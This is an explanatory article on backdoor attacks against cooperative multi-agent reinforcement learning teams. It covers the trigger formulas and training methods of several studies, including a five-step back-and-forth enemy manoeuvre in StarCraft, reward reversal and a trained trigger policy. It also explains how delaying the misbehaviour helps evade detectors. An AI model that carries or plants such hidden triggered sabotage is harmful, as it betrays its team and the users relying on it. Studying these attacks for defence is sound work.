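# Backdoors in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with triggers spread over time and agents

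## Cooperating learned agents and what a backdoor is

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise a shared reward. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action based on what it observes. The learned rule it uses to choose is called its policy. Researchers study such teams for tasks like coordinating self-driving vehicles, controlling traffic signals and distributing computation across a network.

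A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a policy during training and that stays dormant until a particular cue, the trigger, appears. Without the trigger, the agent performs about as well as an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker has more options against a team than against a single agent. One compromised agent can also harm its teammates' performance, and because the agents act over many time steps, the trigger can be a series of events instead of a single unusual input.

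### A squad with limited sight

Much of the research on backdoored teams uses the benchmark introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). It consists of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each allied unit. In the scenario 2s3z, for example, two Stalkers and three Zealots (two kinds of soldier) fight an identical force controlled by the game's built-in script.

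At every time step, each of the five agents receives an observation of the area within a radius of 9 around its unit. The observation lists the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living unit in that circle, along with the latest actions of visible teammates and some terrain features. An agent can attack only within a radius of 6, so it can see some enemies that it cannot attack. It also cannot tell whether a teammate missing from its observation is dead or just outside the circle. *SMACv2* (2022), a paper on the benchmark's successor, notes that the units have no explicit means of communication after training. This condition, in which each agent knows only part of the true situation, is called partial observability.

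Each agent then moves in one of four directions, attacks a particular enemy, stops or does nothing. All five receive the same reward, which by default reflects damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in such teams, uses a version in which a kill earns 10 and a victory 200. A shared reward encourages tactics such as focus fire, in which several units attack the same enemy at once. It also makes learning harder, because an agent cannot tell from the reward alone whether its own attack or a teammate's earned it.

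### The formal setting

The standard model for this kind of problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. With small changes to the notation of Samvelyan and colleagues, it is a tuple

$$G = \langle S, A, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle$$

in which:

- $S$ is the set of true states $s$ of the world, here the condition of every unit on the map.
- $n$ is the number of agents and $A$ the set of actions open to each. Their simultaneous choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
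- $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the joint action moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $r(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the one reward that the whole team receives.
- $O(s, i)$ gives agent $i$ its observation $z_i$, drawn from the set $Z$ of possible observations.
- $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Agent $i$ has a history $\tau_i$ of its own observations and actions, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ assigns a probability to each action given that history. The team aims to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$.

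Exact solutions are infeasible for all but tiny cases. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000) that planning over a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with a small number of agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can exist. Practical methods use neural networks to learn approximate policies.

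### Training together, acting apart

A single controller for the whole squad in 2s3z would have to choose among $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint actions at every step, because each of the five agents has eleven possible actions. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that such controllers failed even on fairly simple two-player tasks. One agent learned something useful while the other became "lazy", because the second agent's exploration hindered the first and lowered the team's reward. Training each agent independently is also difficult, because its teammates keep changing as they learn and it receives rewards for events it neither caused nor saw.

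Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history during training, which usually takes place in a simulator, but each policy can use only its own agent's history during execution. Three algorithms of this type, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, recur throughout the backdoor literature.

VDN, the value-decomposition network of Sunehag and colleagues, estimates the value of a joint action as a sum:

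$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

Here $Q_{tot}$ is the team's expected return after joint action $\mathbf{a}$, given all the histories $\boldsymbol{\tau}$, and $Q_i$ is the contribution that agent $i$'s network computes from its own history. Training fits only the total to the team's reward, and the training signal flows back through the sum into each network. In play, each agent takes the action with the highest $Q_i$. These separate choices also maximise $Q_{tot}$ because it is the sum of the $Q_i$.

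QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, relaxes the sum to a weaker condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

A small mixing network combines the agents' individual values into a team value, using weights that depend on the true state and cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's, which guarantees that the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint choice.

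QMIX can represent some team payoffs that VDN cannot. In one two-agent game, each agent picks A or B, and the team earns 0 if both pick A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both pick B. QMIX can represent these payoffs because B is better for each agent whatever the other does. VDN cannot, because it sums the agents' values, so an agent's switch from A to B must always add the same amount. Here the switch adds 1 if the partner picks A and 7 if the partner picks B. If the payoff for two As rises from 0 to 2, QMIX cannot represent the payoffs either, because each agent's best choice then depends on its partner's.

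MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, works differently. It trains an actor, which is the policy itself, alongside a critic $V(s)$, which estimates how well the team will do from state $s$. The critic may use global information because it plays no part after training. The actor improves by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

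where $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected, and $\rho_t$ is the probability of that action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping removes any incentive to move $\rho_t$ far from 1, which keeps each update small. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, reported median win rates on 2s3z of 100% for MAPPO and 95.3% for QMIX. Clean squads on the easier maps win almost every battle, so a squad that suddenly starts losing stands out clearly in an experiment.

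After training, all three methods discard the sum, mixing network or critic, leaving a set of policies that act independently. While the agents are running, nothing in this design checks whether one agent's choices serve the team. Someone who replaced one policy with a retrained copy of the same architecture would not need to alter any other component.

### Why the agents remember

A single observation often leaves out what an agent most needs to know. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) illustrated the problem with the video game Pong in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Their remedy was a recurrent layer, a part of the network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next. At each step the policy computes

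$$(p_t, h_t) = \pi(z_t, h_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is the current observation, $h_{t-1}$ the memory from the step before, $p_t$ the probabilities of the possible actions and $h_t$ the new memory. (A value-based agent, as in VDN or QMIX, outputs action values in place of probabilities.) Hausknecht and Stone tested the idea on a version of Pong that blanked the screen half the time at random. The recurrent network played well on one frame per step, and some of its units responded to whole events, such as the player missing the ball.

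StarCraft agents need memory for similar reasons. An enemy that has just moved out of sight is still a threat, and a teammate's recent path helps an agent estimate where that teammate is now. The policies that Fang and colleagues attacked therefore all contain a recurrent layer. They point out that an attacker can hide a trigger in the same layer. A network that can record that a ball has just bounced off a wall can also record that an enemy has just made a particular set of moves. A sequential trigger requires this ability because it is spread over several time steps.

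### What makes a policy backdoored

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a compact definition in *BehaviorGuard*, a paper on defences. Let $\pi^{cl}$ be a clean policy, $\pi^{bd}$ the backdoored one and $\pi^{tar}$ the behaviour that the attacker wants. Let $x$ be an ordinary input and $f_\delta(x)$ the same input after the attacker has inserted the trigger $\delta$. Then

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

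The dot stands for the full set of action probabilities. The backdoored policy stays close to the clean one on ordinary input and switches to the target behaviour on triggered input. That behaviour might be one fixed action, random actions or whatever harms the team most. For a sequential trigger, $x$ has to cover several time steps, since no single observation contains the whole trigger.

An earlier paper, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), defines a backdoor by rewards instead of action probabilities. It sets three conditions. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy must earn nearly as much as a clean one. With the trigger, its reward must fall as far below the clean policy's as possible. The clean policy must earn nearly the same with or without the trigger. This definition is looser on input without the trigger, because two policies can earn the same reward while choosing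 different actions. A backdoored agent can therefore pass a check on its rewards and still act measurably differently from a clean one.

The condition on the clean policy separates a backdoor from an adversarial example, the better-known attack on neural networks. In an adversarial attack, the attacker does not interfere with training but finds a small change to the input that exploits a weakness already in the network and makes it err. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the cue in advance and trains the policy to respond to it, so the same cue does nothing to a clean copy. If the cue also disrupted clean copies, the experiment would be measuring ordinary fragility rather than a backdoor.

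### What the attacker can reach

Work on backdoors in cooperative teams usually assumes one of two attackers. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) describes both, and Fang and colleagues kept them in their extension of that work. The first attacker is one of several users who each contribute to a shared system. This attacker takes a clean trained model, retrains it with a backdoor and enters it in the team as a hidden "traitor". The second attacker works at an outside platform that trains the agents for a user who lacks the skills, simulator or computing power to do it.

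Both attackers can alter some of the training observations and the rewards that go with them, but not the structure of the network, so the finished model looks like any other from the outside. Once the team is running, the attacker only needs to control something the agent can see, such as an enemy unit, and doesn't have to tamper with the agent's sensors or software.

The training procedure in both papers runs the teammates' clean policies in a simulator and rewinds it to compare what the teammates do after different actions by the backdoored agent. A participant would therefore need the simulator, as well as copies of those policies or close substitutes for them. A contractor already has all of this.

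Other studies assume attackers with different powers. Kiourti and colleagues consider a strong attacker and a weak one. The strong attacker is an outsourced trainer who can alter states, actions and rewards, while the weak attacker supplies a tampered training environment and can alter only states and rewards. The weak attacker must also avoid notice, because the client runs the training and can watch it. Neither can replace the learning algorithm or the network's architecture. Yu, Yin and colleagues assume a far stronger attacker, who has complete control over training, and a defender who receives only the finished policy and lacks the resources to retrain it.

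### From image patches to teams

Backdoors were already known in image classifiers when Kiourti and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning with *TrojDRL* in 2019. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the screen in Atari video games. During training, they added the patch to a few frames and set the reward to +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 otherwise. If every action had earned a reward, the network would have learned to associate the patch with reward but not with a particular action. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for this targeted attack. Yu, Yin and colleagues later used the same method to build policies that averaged 445 points in the game Breakout without the patch and 33 with it.

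Also in 2019, Yang and colleagues showed that a recurrent agent that saw a patch once would keep pursuing the attacker's goal afterwards. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used an opponent's own moves as the trigger in two-player competitive games. Attacks on cooperating teams followed in 2022 and 2023. The first, MARNet, planted backdoors in all the agents. Two later attacks, one by Chen, Qiu and Zhang and the other by Zheng and colleagues, each compromised only one agent. All three team attacks used instant triggers, which appear in full in a single observation.

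## Triggers made of a sequence of events

An instant trigger must be recognisable to a policy from a single observation, so a monitor that checks observations one at a time may also detect it. The steps of a sequential trigger can each look ordinary, and only the policy's recurrent memory connects them. Researchers first built backdoors whose effect continued after the trigger had disappeared, and later spread the trigger itself over several time steps.

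### A brief cue with a lasting effect

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, trained an agent to cross a grid with holes while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. The user wanted the agent to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wanted it to reach the top left. In some training episodes, a coloured patch appeared for one step at a random time. From then on, the agent earned its reward at the attacker's corner instead of the user's. The backdoored agent reached the user's corner in 93.4% of trials with no patch on the grid size used in training, compared with 94.8% for a clean agent. When a patch appeared at step 12 and vanished, the agent turned towards the attacker's corner and kept going.

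The agent's network used long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent layer whose memory cells follow the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the content of the cells at step $t$, $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the layer's previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ take values between 0 and 1. A cell whose forget gate stays near 1 and whose input gate stays near 0 keeps nearly the same value over many steps, so it can record that something happened much earlier.

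Yang and colleagues ran the backdoored agent 350 times with the patch and 350 times without it. The values in some cells jumped when the patch appeared and then recovered, while other cells did not react. In a few cells, the value moved to a new level and stayed there, which never happened in the clean agent. When the researchers overwrote the values in those few cells by hand, the agent still avoided the holes but headed for the other corner. The network had apparently stored its choice of goal in these cells, separately from its skill at navigation.

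### From a cue to a pattern

The patch was still an artificial mark that someone had to place in the agent's view. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed et al., 2021) instead used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger. In four simulated contests between two robots, including races and sumo wrestling, the opponent stood still for a few steps and then played normally. The researchers built a player by hand that switched from a winning policy to a fast-losing one when it received a signal that the opponent had shown the trigger. They then trained an LSTM to imitate this player without the signal, so the network had to detect the trigger from its observations. The LSTM had to lose quickly because its memory of the trigger would fade.

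In a race between four-legged robots, the backdoored agent won 49.9% of games without the cue and 23.8% when its opponent gave the cue by standing still. Its win rate generally fell as the pause grew longer, from 40.9% after 5 steps to 16.5% after 30 and 5.0% after 100. The baseline matched two normal agents, so it does not show how a clean agent would perform against an opponent that stands still. Part of the drop could come from the opponent's unfamiliar behavior rather than the backdoor.

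Standing still looks the same at every step, so this cue has a length but no internal order. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the order. Their triggers are constraints that relate observations at different steps, such as

$$d_1 - d_2 < 20 \quad \text{and} \quad d_3 - d_2 > 10$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are successive readings. The readings 50, 40, 55 form a trigger. The same numbers in the order 55, 50, 40 do not, and no reading means anything alone.

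They tested four such triggers, each four to six steps long, on a program that assigns computing jobs to machines in a data centre. The attacker is a customer who submits a particular series of jobs. One trigger includes a rise of 90 to 100 between two consecutive readings. If the readings are job sizes, which the simulation drew with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, a rise in that range would occur by chance in about one pair of jobs in 1,900. The trigger's other conditions make the full pattern much rarer. Performance fell after 97.5% of triggers on average. The researchers kept every trigger to ten steps or fewer because LSTM memory is limited. A trigger containing an if-then-else rule was the hardest to learn, and a larger recurrent layer made it easier.

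*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) uses a trigger defined over space as well as time. In a driving simulator, the attacker drives near a self-driving car, cuts in front of it, cruises briefly, then returns to the next lane and slows down. A formula sets conditions on the attacker's distance, lane and speed at successive steps. The paper adds a list of driving commands because the formula alone gives an attacker little idea of how to drive. The attacks on cooperative teams also pair a formula with a list of actions.

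### The formal definition

In their 2024 attack on StarCraft squads, Yu and colleagues define a spatiotemporal trigger as a pair

$$\mathcal{T} = (\Psi, \zeta)$$

in which $\Psi$ is a logical formula about positions and $\zeta$ is a list of actions. The formula consists of constraints of the form

$$\psi := g(s^b, s^e) \sim C$$

where $s^b$ is the position of the backdoored agent, $s^e$ is the position of the attacker's unit, $g$ is an arithmetic operation, $\sim$ is a comparison such as $<$ or $\geq$, and $C$ is a constant. In the published examples $g$ is subtraction, so each constraint limits how far the attacker's unit is from the agent along one axis. The label $\psi_{(i,x)}$ marks a constraint on the east–west offset at step $i$, and $\psi_{(i,y)}$ one on the north–south offset.

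An attacker can join constraints with "and" or "or". The definition also allows $ite(\psi_1, \psi_2, \psi_3)$, which requires $\psi_2$ if $\psi_1$ is true and $\psi_3$ if it is false. For a trigger that lasts $N$ steps and ends at step $t$, the action list is

$$\zeta = (a^e_{t-N+1}, \dots, a^e_t)$$

where $a^e_i$ is what the attacker's unit does at step $i$.

A StarCraft agent does not observe its enemies' actions, so it never receives the action list $\zeta$ directly. It can detect their moves only through changes in position, which $\Psi$ describes. The attacker uses $\zeta$ to produce those changes.

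### Five steps in StarCraft

The example that Yu and colleagues work through, and use in their experiments, lasts five steps. An enemy unit starts almost exactly due east of the backdoored agent and moves west, east, west and east:

| Time step | East–west offset | North–south offset | Enemy's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t-4$ | 8.8 to 9.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | west |
| $t-3$ | 6.1 to 6.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | east |
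| $t-2$ | 8.8 to 9.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | west |
| $t-1$ | 6.1 to 6.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | east |
| $t$ | 8.8 to 9.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | not specified |

Each step has two conditions, and all ten must hold:

$$\Psi = \bigwedge_{k=0}^{4} \left( \psi_{(t-k,\,x)} \wedge \psi_{(t-k,\,y)} \right)$$

The outer position lies just inside the edge of the agent's view, at a radius of 9. The enemy steps inwards and back out twice. Fang and colleagues use the same trigger in rescaled units, with the outer position at 0.98 to 1.00 and the inner one at 0.68 to 0.70.

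No single step identifies the trigger because the enemy visits only two positions, the outer one three times and the inner one twice. The enemy is in the same position when the trigger starts and when it is completed, so a policy without memory could not tell these two steps apart by that position.

Remembering the last three observations is not enough either. The trigger is O-I-O-I-O, where O is the outer position and I is the inner one. The last three observations are O-I-O both at step $t$, when the trigger is complete, and at step $t-2$, when only three of its five observations have occurred. A policy needs to remember at least four observations to tell these steps apart, since I-O-I-O first appears at step $t$.

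### How the memory adds up the steps

A simple counter shows what the recurrent layer has to achieve. Let $m_t$ be the number of trigger steps matched so far, starting at 0, and let $z_t$ be the current observation. Then

$$m_t = \begin{cases} m_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } z_t \text{ fits the next step of the trigger} \\ 1 & \text{if it does not, but fits the first step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

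The counter goes to 1 when the enemy appears at the outer position, to 2 when the enemy steps inwards, and to 3 when the enemy steps back. If the enemy then moves elsewhere, the counter returns to 0. The backdoor activates only when the complete sequence brings the counter to 5.

The StarCraft policies track the sequence with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, rather than an explicit counter. Its memory is a list of 64 numbers that the agent also uses for ordinary fighting. Retraining adjusts the network so that these numbers end up different after the full sequence than after other events. In a poisoned episode, the attacker replaces the backdoored agent's normal reward with a malicious one once the trigger is complete. The agent can do well under both rewards only if its memory indicates which one applies. The training signal, passed back through the recurrent steps,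 therefore strengthens any traces of the enemy's earlier positions that help distinguish the two cases.

A trigger made of a sequence of events works only if the training data keep those events in order. Reinforcement learning often trains on individual steps drawn at random from a store of past experience, which would break up the sequence. Yu and colleagues therefore sampled runs of consecutive steps in their scheduling study, and the StarCraft attacks replay whole episodes.

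This procedure does not guarantee that the network learns the full five-step sequence. If an enemy almost never steps in and out at the edge of view except when the attacker is inserting the trigger, nearly every O-I-O in the training data leads to a full trigger. A network that reacts at step $t-2$ then loses only a couple of steps of normal reward. To learn the exact pattern, the network needs examples in which the sequence begins and then stops or changes.

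### Why the misbehaviour comes later

In both StarCraft attacks, the malicious reward begins when the trigger is complete and continues for a fixed number of steps, called the attack period. The backdoored agent therefore has no incentive to misbehave during the early steps of the trigger, which could still turn out to be ordinary events. Fang and colleagues describe this as separating the trigger from the attack. Their procedure adds no waiting time, however, so the lag between the trigger and the odd behavior comes from the lengths of the trigger and the attack period. By the time the agent behaves oddly, most of the trigger has passed. Fang and colleagues say this lag is why detectors fail when they expect an unusual input and an unusual response at the same moment.

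A longer delay may be possible, which Yang and colleagues compare to the incubation period of a virus. An agent could detect the trigger, keep acting normally and change its behaviour only when it reaches an important decision. An investigator who looked for the cause just before the change would not find it.

The network also needs its memory during the attack period, because once the enemy unit returns to its usual behaviour, nothing in view shows that the attack is under way. The network has to retain that the trigger occurred and some measure of how long ago. In the scheduling study, attacks designed to last three to seven steps came within 7% of the intended length on average in every setting, and the scheduler's performance soon returned to normal afterwards.

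Yu and Liu limit the attack because a malicious reward that lasted for the rest of every poisoned episode would fill the training data with bad behaviour and damage the agent's normal performance. It would also make the backdoor easier to detect.

The StarCraft experiments are a weaker test of whether the misbehaviour stops on time. On the map 8m, where eight Marines fight eight others, the attack period is 20 steps, and in the episode that Yu and colleagues analyse it runs from step 11 to step 30. The clean battle they compare it with was over by step 31. The attack therefore continued until about the end of the fight, leaving little time to see whether the agent recovered.

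### How exact and how rare the pattern is

Calling a sequential trigger stealthy implies that normal events will not set it off. The StarCraft formula is demanding because the enemy must be inside a square 0.2 units across at each of the five steps, and each square covers about 1/6,400 of the area the agent can see. The squares also move with the agent. If the agent takes a step during the sequence, the same four enemy moves no longer produce the right offsets, so the attacker has to adjust the moves or act while the agent is standing still. In the experiments, a program searched for an enemy already in the starting square, took control of it for the sequence and then released it. Neither StarCraft paper reports how often the program found such an enemy or how often the sequence then succeeded.

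Triggers are more likely to occur by accident in simpler environments. Fang and colleagues also attacked agents in Pursuit, a game in which a team surrounds evaders on a grid. Their trigger is an evader that walks around a small square by moving west, south, east and then north. If the evader started in the right cell and the agent stayed still, an evader choosing each of its four moves at random from these directions would complete the loop once in 256 attempts on average.

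In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), Chen, Feng and colleagues planted backdoors in simulated self-driving cars, using the paths of other vehicles as triggers. With one trigger, the car swerves left when two vehicles pass it at the same moment, one on each side. They searched 50,000 records of real American traffic and found this pattern in 0.13% of passing events. At that rate, a car that others pass 100 times a day would meet the trigger by chance about once a week.

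A count of exact matches can still understate the risk, because the network generalises from the examples the attacker inserts and may respond to many sequences that don't satisfy the formula. Chen and colleagues found that cars trained only on normal driving and on the trigger also reacted when a single vehicle passed. In tests with similar but incorrect manoeuvres, these cars failed to finish their trips 78% to 100% of the time across three difficulty levels and two triggers.

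The researchers then added such near misses to the training data, paired with correct driving, and the failure rate fell to between 0 and 13%. The remaining failures may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since the same cars failed 15% to 33% of trips on the medium and hard maps when no trigger was present. But the test was also easy, because it left out the closest imitations. Chen and colleagues score each manoeuvre by how well it fits the trigger, with anything above 0 counting as a match. Their near misses all scored below −15, so neither the training nor the test included manoeuvres between −15 and 0. When they raised the cut-off to −10 to include closer imitations, the true trigger became less reliable, with the simultaneous pass causing failure in 91% of trips on the easy map instead of 100%.

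Restricting the trigger to a specific speed was harder. A trigger designed for vehicles travelling at 60 mph worked at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, and adding near-miss examples at other speeds did not narrow the range. This tolerance makes the trigger easier for an attacker to perform, but it also makes accidental activation more likely.

Some false activations occur without anything resembling the trigger. On a 23-by-23 grid with no holes and no patch, the backdoored agent of Yang and colleagues always went to the attacker's corner. The reported success rate was zero over 1,000 trials, but these amount to a single case because an empty grid is identical every time. Between about steps 23 and 30, a run of ordinary observations pushed the cells that stored the goal out of their normal range, much as the patch would have done. Most of the other false activations the team found also occurred in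 layouts unlike those used in training. The researchers suggest penalising the agent for false activations, though it would then miss some real triggers.

Neither StarCraft paper tests event sequences that nearly match the trigger. Their best evidence is that squads with a backdoored member win almost as often as clean ones when no trigger is present, so accidental activations cannot be causing many losses. However, those battles are against the game's built-in script, which may never move a unit back and forth at the edge of an agent's view. A direct test would have an enemy stop after the third position, or make all four moves slightly too far north, and record whether the backdoored agent abandons the fight.

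## Ways a backdoor can involve several agents

Even a trigger spread over many time steps needs only one agent to detect it. An attacker can bring in more agents by planting the backdoor in several policies, by making one agent's behaviour the trigger for others, or by having several participants poison the training. The phrase "spread across agents" can therefore mean at least four different designs:

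| Design | Who carries the backdoor | What activates it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in every agent | The whole team | A change in the environment that each agent sees for itself | Control of the whole team's training and a way to alter the environment |
| Relational trigger | One agent | Another unit's position or movement relative to that agent | Access to one agent's training and control of the other unit |
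| Triggering teammate | The whole team | Actions by one member of the team | Control of the whole team's training and a signal to that member |
| Assembled backdoor | A learner that averages other agents' policies | Fragments of a trigger, one from each attacker | Several participants whose policies the learner accepts |

### A backdoor in every agent

MARNet (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022) extended single-agent attacks to a whole team. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022), the attacker changes the environment directly during training, and agents that observe the change then take the worst actions that a separate expert model suggests. Yu, Yin and colleagues divide the method into three modules that design the trigger, poison the actions and alter the rewards.

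Each agent reacts to its own observation, so the agents don't need to communicate. The damage depends on how many of them see the trigger. In StarCraft, a trigger might be 8 units from one soldier but 12 from another. The second soldier, with a sight radius of 9, wouldn't see it and would fight as usual.

An outside contractor who trains the whole team could carry out this attack, but a participant who supplies one agent could not. Fang and colleagues list the need to backdoor every agent among the weaknesses of earlier work. Backdooring every agent also gives a defender more chances to find the backdoor. If an inspector has a perfect test but time to examine only one policy in a team of five, the inspector will always find a backdoor that all five agents have, but has a one in five chance of finding a backdoor that only one agent has.

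### Triggers that relate two agents

A trigger can also be a relation between two agents, such as the distance between them. For example, Yu, Yan and Liu's StarCraft trigger is a series of offsets between an enemy and the backdoored agent. Only one of the two agents needs a backdoor, while the other just has to move into position.

A single distance would make a poor trigger. If an enemy were equally likely to be anywhere in the agent's circle of view, it would be between 8.8 and 9.0 units away 4.4% of the time. Real units aren't spread out so evenly, but ordinary battles would still often activate such a backdoor.

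One4All (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also compromises a single agent. According to Yu, Yin and colleagues, its two versions, SNPA and TAPA, manipulate that agent's observations or its reward function. In such attacks, the harm to the rest of the team has to come from the compromised agent's behaviour, since its teammates' policies are clean.

### A teammate that triggers the others

In Chen, Qiu and Zhang's attack, one team member, the adversary agent, activates backdoors in its teammates' policies by acting in a way that changes what they observe. Wang and colleagues had already used an opponent's actions as a trigger in two-player contests, but their method did not account for a victim that might not see those actions, as can happen in a StarCraft squad when a teammate is out of sight.

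A trigger action that teammates do not observe also disrupts training. Their observations in the poisoned episode look much like those in a clean one, but the rewards are malicious. Clean and poisoned training then interfere with each other because they push the network toward opposite behavior in nearly the same situation.

Repeating the trigger action would make teammates more likely to see it, but would also make the adversary agent easier to catch. Chen, Qiu and Zhang therefore trained a separate network, the trigger policy, to decide when to take the action. To train it, they needed to measure how much the action changes the teammates' observations. They decided against rewinding the simulator to compare the next observations with and without the action, because many environments cannot be rewound and an action can have effects several steps later.

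Instead, they used random network distillation, a technique for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Two small networks, $\bar{E}$ and $E$, each convert an observation $z$ into 64 numbers. The weights of $\bar{E}$ are random and never change. $E$ learns to reproduce the output of $\bar{E}$, but only on observations from clean episodes. The two outputs are therefore close for familiar observations and tend to differ for unfamiliar ones. The distance between them is the auxiliary reward:

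$$r^{obs}(z) = \lVert E(z) - \bar{E}(z) \rVert$$

At each step $t$, the trigger policy looks at the adversary agent's own observation and outputs a decision $d_t$, which is 1 for a trigger action and 0 otherwise. Its reward is

$$r^{tri}_t = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r^{obs}(z_{k,t+1}) - \alpha d_t$$

where $n$ is the size of the team, $i$ is the adversary agent and $z_{k,t+1}$ is what teammate $k$ observes one step later. The constant $\alpha$ is the cost of a trigger action, which the researchers set to the average value of $r^{obs}$ in the sampled episodes. Because training maximises the total over the episode, with later steps counting for less, a trigger action pays only if it makes the teammates' observations unusual enough to outweigh this cost.

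An external one-bit signal determines whether the attack can happen. The attacker can send the signal or build a timer into the adversary agent. The agent's policy receives an extra input, which is $d_t$ when the signal is on and 0 when it is off. The trigger action is whatever the policy chooses when this input is 1, so the agent learns it along with the rest of its behaviour.

Training starts with a clean period, in which the team learns to fight and $E$ learns what normal observations look like. After that, the signal is on in half of the episodes. Once a trigger action occurs, the attacker reverses the sign of every later team reward in that episode, which teaches all the agents to lose. Anyone watching the training could easily notice poisoning on this scale, but the attacker here is a contractor on the cloud platform that runs the training.

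Chen, Qiu and Zhang assume that the attacker can change rewards and actions during training but cannot access the model's parameters. Their method nevertheless adds an input and a second network to the adversary agent. Fang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on an additional network, and a client who knew the agent's intended architecture could look for one.

### How much of the damage comes from the teammates

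Chen, Qiu and Zhang trained teams with QMIX on three StarCraft maps. In 3s_vs_3z, three Stalkers fight three Zealots. In 8m, the team has eight Marines. In MMM, it has seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, which heals other units. The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones that they adapted to the same setting.

On 3s_vs_3z, the trained trigger policy used fewer trigger actions as training continued. The team failed more often in triggered episodes, while its win rate in clean episodes changed little. A version based on Yang and colleagues' training method gave erratic results. A version of BACKDOORL kept its high win rate in clean episodes but did not reach a high failure rate in triggered ones, although ten trigger actions worked better than five. The trained trigger policy also became erratic when random numbers replaced the auxiliary reward, so the measure of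 unfamiliarity was helping.

They then tested three versions of each team in 128 triggered episodes. The table gives the average return, which is the total reward over an episode:

| Map and adversary agent | Clean team | Backdoored adversary agent, clean teammates | Whole team backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z, Stalker | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 |
| 8m, Marine | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| MMM, Marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 |
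| MMM, Medivac | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 |

In untriggered episodes, the fully backdoored teams earned between 18.98 and 19.78, about the same as clean teams.

Chen, Qiu and Zhang interpret the middle column as showing that clean teammates react little to the trigger and keep trying to win. The column also shows how much damage the adversary agent does when its teammates have no backdoor. On 3s_vs_3z, the return falls by 18.66 when the whole team carries the backdoor and by 11.83, or 63% as much, when only the adversary agent does. The equivalent figures are 54% on 8m, 65% with the Marauder and 38% with the Medivac.

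The backdoors in the teammates explain the rest of the loss, which is still large. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the trigger actions from that of the adversary agent's own sabotage, because the reversed rewards also train that agent to lose. A better test would have the adversary agent perform its trigger actions and then return to normal play. If clean teammates still won and backdoored ones lost, the trigger would be responsible for the loss.

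The method was less effective on MMM when the adversary agent was a Marine, and did only about as well as BACKDOORL. The measured difference between the teammates' observations in clean and triggered episodes stayed around zero. Chen, Qiu and Zhang attribute this to the Marine's limited influence on the team. A Marine worked well as the adversary agent on 8m, so the result apparently depends on the unit's role in a particular team.

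The 2022 paper contains no tests of defences. The journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026), adds both a study of defence methods and advice on deploying multi-agent systems.

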